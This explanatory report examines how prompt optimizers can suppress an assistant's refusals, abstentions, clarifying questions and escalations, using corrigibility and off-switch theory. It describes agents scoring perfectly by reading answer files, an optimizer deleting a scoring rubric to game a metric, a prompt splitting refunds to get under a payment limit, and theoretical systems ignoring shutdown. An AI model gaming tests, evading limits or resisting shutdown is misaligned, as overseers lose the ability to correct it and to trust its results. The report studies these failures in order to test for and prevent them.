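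Some effects of an optimized prompt can't be predicted by reading it. Agrawal and colleagues' search added trivia about honey and the Nile to a math prompt. The trivia contained no instruction to get answers wrong, but accuracy fell sharply.

### How bad prompts won in production

Wahi's field report covers ten test suites and about 50 rounds of optimizing prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment. None of the suites measured deferral, but two of the reported failures show how a score can rise while a prompt loses necessary instructions.

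In the first, a language model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. The optimizer replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned text without any ratings, and the program that read its output silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original ratings, many of which were 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the prompt without a rubric. A person who audited the result caught the mistake, and anyone who read the prompt would have caught it too.

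The second failure is closer to a lost clarifying question, because the scorer penalized correct behavior. A program that imported human reviews labeled a contract compliant if it didn't find a particular piece of text, so it wrongly labeled as compliant an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the scorer counted this as a false alarm, and the optimizer removed the tax rules from the prompt. A reviewer could see the deletion in the prompt, but would need to know the tax rules to recognize it as a mistake.

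In response, Wahi's system runs four mechanical checks on every proposed change:

- It adds no more than one worked example.
- It makes no more than two edits to the instructions, or five if an earlier step has called for a restructuring.
- It doesn't tell the model to read files, search or run commands.
- The prompt still loads, and its required output format is unchanged.

A language model then reviews the wording, but it can't overrule a mechanical rejection. If the change passes, the system runs the tasks again and undoes the change if the score falls. In larger suites, it also hides some cases from the models that propose and review changes.

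Wahi's records are good evidence against relying on a reviewer alone. Of 13 rejections and reversals, six were changes that had passed the mechanical checks and the language model's review but then lowered the score. One of the six cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. A human reviewer might have caught some of these changes, but no human comparison exists.

The system also includes cases that an agent can't pass without seeing the answers. The first was included by accident. It was a contract case whose reference answer called a period in a standard introduction a fatal violation. Some agents had found files containing the answers, so they passed it and scored 47 out of 47 on that suite, while an agent without file access scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score.

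Passing an impossible case is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating, because coincidence or a faulty scorer can also cause it. In the paper comparing weights, selection and prompts, Wahi recommends reporting these cases separately, because adding them to the main score would reward wrong answers.

A developer could adapt the idea to deferral by asking a question the assistant shouldn't be able to answer, such as what code is on a gift card that the shop has no record of. If the assistant supplies a code instead of abstaining, it has guessed, but if the code matches the one in the answer file, it has probably seen the file.

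None of Wahi's checks would protect deferral as they stand. The score used to decide whether to reverse a change is a task score, so a change that stops the model from asking a question it should ask could raise it. A developer could add a fifth mechanical check that rejects any edit to the sentences about refusing, abstaining, asking and escalating. This would prevent deletions, but the optimizer could still add instructions that override those sentences.

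The evidence on how well the checks work is also limited. It comes from one author's systems, which used a single model family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Many suites had hidden sets of only four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 points. The count of 13 also includes the deleted rubric, which Wahi elsewhere credits a human audit with catching. The report shows that these failures happen but not how many the checks prevent, because it has no comparison runs of the same searches without the checks.

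### A release test for deferral

A developer can test deferral directly by running the initial and optimized prompts on the same items. These should come in close pairs, as in a search set that includes refusals. For the shop assistant, the pairs could look like this:

| Kind of deferral | Deferring is right | Completing the task is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Redirect a parcel on a former partner's account | Redirect a parcel on the customer's own account |
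| Abstention | "Does this glove contain latex?", with no materials listed | The same question, with materials listed |
| Clarifying question | "I want to send back the trainers," with two pairs on the account | The same message, with one pair on the account |
| Escalation | A $900 refund, above the assistant's limit | A $40 refund, within the limit |

The developer should run both prompts with the same model version, tools and length limit that customers will get, then compare the results item by item. A *lost deferral* is an item where the model deferred correctly under the initial prompt but not under the optimized one, and a *gained deferral* is the reverse. A clarifying question should count as a correct deferral only if it asks about the missing detail.

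Suppose the results on 150 items where deferring is right are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Deferred under the optimized prompt | Did not defer under the optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred under the initial prompt | 118 | 17 |
| Did not defer under the initial prompt | 5 | 10 |

The deferral rate fell from 90% to 82%. The model stopped deferring on 17 items and started deferring on 5, a net loss of 12. If the optimized prompt had made no real difference, each of these 22 items would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time (McNemar's test). Because only 22 items switched, a person can read all of those responses instead of relying on an automatic judge.

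The developer should also look at which items switched. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how language models score transcripts, found that prompts typically had small effects, but that a change could greatly improve a few cases while making others worse. If the 17 lost deferrals all concern refunds above the limit, the developer has a specific problem to fix. Scattered losses more likely reflect a general shift toward completing tasks.

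The other half of each pair shows what the developer gained. Suppose the assistant needlessly deferred on 18 of the 150 matching items under the initial prompt and on 6 under the optimized one. That is also an 8-point change, but in the developer's favor. If 5% of real requests call for deferral, then out of every 1,000 requests the optimized prompt loses about 4 correct deferrals and avoids about 76 needless ones. The optimized prompt is worse only if losing a correct deferral does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless deferral. That could easily be the case when the assistant might refund the wrong person, but probably not when it is answering questions about trainers.

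### Responses without a readable result

Some responses reach the length limit before the model has either deferred or completed the task. The developer should count these separately, because they made abstention appear to collapse in Han and Kim's first results. If 100 of 150 responses defer, 30 don't, and 20 are incomplete, the deferral rate is between 67% and 80%. Rerunning the test with a higher limit shows which figure is closer.

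The scorer can also fail to parse a complete response. *apo failure modes*, a dataset of errors made under optimized prompts, includes a math problem where the model correctly calculated that a house cost $90,000. The scorer marked the answer wrong, apparently because of how the model had formatted the number.

Developers shouldn't rely on a language model alone to find these cases, though. A language model wrote the dataset's labels, which often attribute failures to the scorer being unable to read a boxed answer. But 96.5% of answers under the same prompt were scored as correct, so the scorer could presumably read most boxed answers, and some of the supposed formatting errors may be real mistakes.

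### Why the test needs repeated runs

A model can respond differently to the same item from run to run. Suppose it has a 90% chance of correctly deferring on each item under either prompt. With one run per prompt on 150 items, about 13 or 14 items (9%) would look like lost deferrals and about as many would look like gained ones. A developer who counted only the losses would wrongly blame the optimized prompt.

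Repeated runs reduce this noise. The developer can run each item five times under each prompt, calculate the share of runs in which the model defers, and average the differences across items. A majority vote for each item would hide some losses. If the model goes from deferring in all five runs to deferring in three, the vote stays the same even though two customers in five now get a guess.

Repeated runs don't replace more items, because five runs on 50 items cover only 50 situations and the optimized prompt may fail in others. It also helps to run the initial prompt twice and compare the results, which shows how many items switch by chance.

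Testing a prompt takes far more tokens than reading it. In the one search for which Wahi gives full figures, proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tasks took about 45 million. So it makes sense to read a prompt first and test it only if nothing is obviously wrong.

### How small a loss the test can detect

The number of items needed depends on the net loss *d* and on the share of items *s* that switch in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly

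$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{s} + 0.84\sqrt{s-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

items where deferring is right. The table applies this to three test sizes, with one run per prompt. The second column assumes that no items switch toward deferring, and the third assumes that 5% of them do. The last column gives the highest rate of lost deferrals that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, if the test finds none at all.

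| Items where deferring is right | Detectable net loss, no gains | Detectable net loss, gains on 5% of items | Possible rate of loss if the test finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 points | 22 points | 6% |
| 150 | 5 points | 10 points | 2% |
| 500 | 1.6 points | 5 points | 0.6% |

Fifty items are enough to detect a collapse like the one Richter and colleagues found on math questions, but even a 5-point loss can matter in a large service. If a shop handles 100,000 requests a month and 2% of them call for deferral, a loss of that size adds 100 wrong responses.

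These numbers apply to each kind of deferral separately. If a developer divides 150 items equally among refusals, abstentions, clarifying questions and escalations, each group has fewer than 40. An increase in clarifying questions could hide a loss of escalations in the total, and the escalation group would be too small to show that loss.

Finding no significant loss isn't enough to approve a prompt, because a small test rarely finds one. A better rule sets the largest loss the developer would accept and approves the prompt only if the test rules out anything larger. With *b* lost and *c* gained deferrals on *n* items, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the net loss is

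$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example with 17 lost and 5 gained, the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. If the developer accepts a loss of at most 5 points, the prompt fails. A prompt with 5 lost and 5 gained on 150 items would pass, since the upper end of its interval is about 4 points. With 2 lost and 2 gained on 50 items, the upper end is about 8 points, so the prompt would fail even though there was no net loss in the test. A developer who wants a strict limit needs a larger test.

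When a prompt fails, the developer can use the lost deferrals to decide which instructions to reread. They can then delete a suspect instruction, such as the one about reasonable assumptions, and rerun the lost items and their matching tasks. If the assistant defers again on the lost items and still completes the matching tasks, the instruction was probably responsible.

The repaired prompt then needs to be tested on new items. As Wahi notes in the comparison of the three methods, even an overall score leaks information if a developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a prompt that loses too many deferrals. If a developer tries five such prompts and releases the first to pass, the chance of releasing one of them is about 41%.

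## What does suppressed deferral do to human control of an AI system?

When the shop assistant pays a $900 refund that it should have escalated, the shop may lose money, and its staff lose control over a decision that was theirs to make. Nobody seems to have measured this loss of control in an experiment on prompt optimizers. The arguments about it draw on theoretical work about when an AI system should let a person decide, and much of that work is older than today's optimizers.

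### Corrigibility is not the same as asking

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. Such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least to report that they are broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. Soares and colleagues expected capable systems to lack these properties by default, because a system pursuing almost any goal achieves less of it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal.

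Corrigibility mainly concerns how a system responds when people step in. When a system asks a clarifying question or escalates, it stops on its own and gives someone else the decision. An assistant that never asks questions can still be corrigible if it stops whenever staff tell it to, but one that asks before every refund is not corrigible if it ignores the reply. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on how robots learn what people want, describes a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion. That robot would be corrigible but too annoying to be useful. A better robot would sometimes act without asking and still shut off when told to, though it's unclear whether that counts as fully corrigible.

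Asking still matters for correction, because people can only correct what they know about. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an extreme case. At each step, an agent either acts or asks, and a person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can change the action only if the agent asked. Overman and Bayati excluded other interventions to represent systems where forcing the agent to stop is impractical or impossible. There, a prompt that stops the agent from asking removes all of the person's control over its actions. The same prompt removes less control in a shop where staff read a log every evening and can cancel the day's refunds.

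### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent gains by letting a person decide. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but it doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to maximize the value to the person, so its gain from waiting is

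$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. If the person always judges correctly, the gain is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The $900 refund can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the customer's claim is honest. Paying an honest claim is worth 10 to the shop, and paying a fraudulent one costs it 30. Paying at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the assistant waits for staff who always judge correctly, they approve the honest claims and block the others, so the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The gain of 6 is the average loss that staff prevent, 0.2 × 30.

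Now suppose staff make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the claim is honest or not. If *p* is the chance of an honest claim, *G* the benefit of paying one and *L* the harm of paying a fraudulent one, waiting beats paying at once when

$$e < \frac{(1-p)L}{pG+(1-p)L}$$

| Chance that the claim is honest | Pay at once | Wait for perfect staff | Gain from waiting | Staff error rate below which waiting is better |
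|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | none |

As the assistant becomes more certain, it gains less from deferring to a human, and smaller human errors can cancel that gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

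Staff can also judge badly because the system sends them too many approval requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting these requests stop looking closely at what they approve. If staff approve every refund without reading the claim, waiting is worth 2 in the first row, the same as paying at once, so the shop gains nothing from having a person in the loop.

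An instruction such as "Complete the request in your first reply" makes the assistant behave as if it were in the last row, whatever the real chance of fraud. The comparison is only about behavior, since language models don't necessarily calculate expected values as the robot in the game does.

### What a completion score leaves out

The robot in the off-switch game tries to benefit the person, whereas a prompt optimizer searches for prompts that raise a score. For example, 80 of 100 refund claims might be honest and 20 fraudulent. One metric could give a point for every refund paid, and another for every honest claim paid and every fraudulent claim refused.

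| | Pays every claim | Escalates every claim, and staff judge correctly | Escalates every claim, and nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for refunds paid | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Points for correct endings | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Value to the shop | 200 | 800 | 0 |

When staff reply, the first metric scores paying every claim 20 points higher than escalating. All 20 points come from fraudulent refunds that staff would have stopped, which cost the shop 600. The second metric correctly ranks escalating higher, but only if the test includes staff who reply. Without them, escalating earns only the 20 points for leaving fraudulent claims unpaid.

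The second metric still understates the harm. A fraudulent refund and an unpaid honest claim each count as one missed point, although the fraudulent refund costs the shop three times as much. Overman and Bayati's safety result requires a reward that accounts for both safety violations and the burden of asking. A completion score accounts for neither, except when asking leaves a task unfinished.

### When is it better not to defer?

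The off-switch argument doesn't mean that an agent should always defer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of their preferences is sound, the second robot does better on average, but only because it sometimes disobeys. For example, a car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

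The result can reverse if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models left out things the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended erring on the side of obedience until such models are more reliable. A metric that omits the harm of a fraudulent refund is similar to a model that leaves out something the person cares about, so their advice seems to favor keeping escalations even when the need for them is doubtful. This is an inference, because they studied whether robots follow orders, not whether they ask for them.

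Even a small chance that a user's answer is misleading can also make asking worse than acting. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant is 90% sure that its user wants a particular hotel. Booking it immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers accurately. If the reply is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better on average. Neth cautions that whether the assistant defers then depends on its starting beliefs about the user, which may be as hard to get right as the goals that deferring was meant to correct.

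*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that acting without asking can be best even when the user never makes a mistake. In one example, the assistant knows whether a script for deleting files is meant for an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which system they have. If the assistant always waits for approval, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the script for the old system at once and waits only with the script for the new system, which would crash an old computer, the average payoff is 1.75.

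The problem in this example is that the user has to decide without knowing which script it is. If the assistant could tell them, the user could make every decision and the average payoff would be 2. An escalation is therefore more useful if it includes what the assistant knows. "Please review this case" may help staff less than "This account has added three delivery addresses since Monday."

### Is losing these deferrals a loss of control?

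A developer could argue that suppressed deferral doesn't reduce human control, since they chose the metric and the optimizer raised it. Needless deferral is a defect, and removing it can improve oversight because staff have fewer cases and can give each one more attention. The developer can read the prompt and restore the old version in minutes. The system also doesn't resist being corrected or switched off, and such resistance was what worried Soares and colleagues.

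Critics can reply that choosing a metric isn't the same as choosing everything that raises it. The developer in the original shop example wanted more orders handled correctly and never decided that the assistant should stop asking which trainers a customer meant. The developer may not find out that it has stopped, because the metric doesn't count lost questions. The people who lose a say may also have had no part in choosing the metric. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, an agent may have to serve its developer, the organization deploying it, its operator and the end user, and whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. Prompt optimization can determine where the shop's customers rank without anyone having discussed it.

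The developer is right that the system remains correctable, which is an important difference from a system that resists shutdown. But the developer has to know that something needs correcting, and escalations are one way of finding out. If staff used to see 20 suspicious refund claims a week and now see none, they may conclude that fraud has stopped. Restoring the old prompt won't recover refunds the assistant has already paid. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight that includes the ability to intervene and override, but people won't know to use that ability in cases they never hear about.

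Suppressing a necessary deferral reduces human control over individual decisions, even if people can still correct the system as a whole. The loss is largest when the deferral was the last chance for someone to stop an action that is hard to undo, and small when someone reviews the action in time to reverse it. There is no loss when the deferral was needless or the person would have approved anything.

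Suppressed deferral is closer to what Overman and Bayati, following the International AI Safety Report, call *passive* loss of control, in which people trust a system too much or can't keep up with its decisions. The experiments on prompt optimizers don't show *active* loss of control, in which an agent deliberately subverts human commands.

### Which deferrals matter most?

Escalation matters most for control because it passes a decision to the person with the authority to make it. Clarifying questions matter when the system uses them to ask for permission or a choice. "Shall I cancel the whole order?" leaves the decision with the customer, whereas a question about a misspelled street name mostly prevents a mistake.

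Abstention mainly affects accuracy, but it also affects human control when a person relies on the answer to supervise something. If an assistant checks refunds for a manager and reports "no problems found" instead of "I couldn't open the payment records", the manager lacks the information needed to step in.

Refusals are different because they override the person making the request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a *submissive* one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. When the assistant refuses someone's request to redirect a parcel on a former partner's account, it protects the account holder's control from someone who has no right to it. But if it refused the shop's instruction to stop paying refunds, it would be resisting correction. A general increase in refusals therefore does not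 amount to more human control.

### The model, the prompt or the whole system?

Developers have to test the model and its optimized prompt together, because a test of the model alone can't detect deferrals that the prompt suppresses. The same applies to corrigibility. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, induced corrigible behavior in language models through their prompts, and an optimizer that rewrites a prompt could presumably remove that behavior.

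Even that is too narrow for judging control, because control also depends on what the surrounding software allows the assistant to do. An optimizer can delete the $900 limit if it is only a sentence in the prompt, but if the payment system enforces the limit, the assistant can't pay the refund whatever its prompt contains.

Carey (2017) made a similar argument about shutdown in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In one of the paper's games, a system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its model of what the person values. A system with this error ignores an instruction to shut down, and no human strategy has a positive expected value. If the designer hard-codes the response to that instruction, the person has a strategy with an expected value of 0.9. Carey concluded that a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified module rather than on the system's whole model of human values.

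However, hard-coding isn't always enough. In another of Carey's games, the system avoids the situation where the shutdown instruction works. An optimized prompt could have a similar effect if it told the assistant to split large refunds into payments below the limit. The payment system would therefore also have to check the total.

Assistants can also behave differently together than alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes two countries whose AI systems respond to cyber threats. Each system would wait for human approval if the other were switched off. But if each expects the other to act without approval, acting first becomes the better choice for both, and each gets a payoff of 3 instead of the 6 it would get if both waited. A shop's assistants probably don't compete like this, but the example shows that testing each one separately may not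 be enough.

If the developer runs the optimizer repeatedly, the assessment should include the optimizer as well. When staff notice the missing escalations and put the rule back in the prompt, the next run may remove it again if it uses the same metric. The optimizer isn't resisting anyone, and the developer can stop it or change the metric at any time, but a correction to the prompt alone may not last. This follows from how the search works, though nobody seems to have tested it.

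One remedy is to rank human control above the task score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent design that puts deference to people and access to the off switch ahead of task reward. A prompt optimizer would apply the same priority if it rejected every candidate prompt that exceeded a fixed limit on lost escalations.
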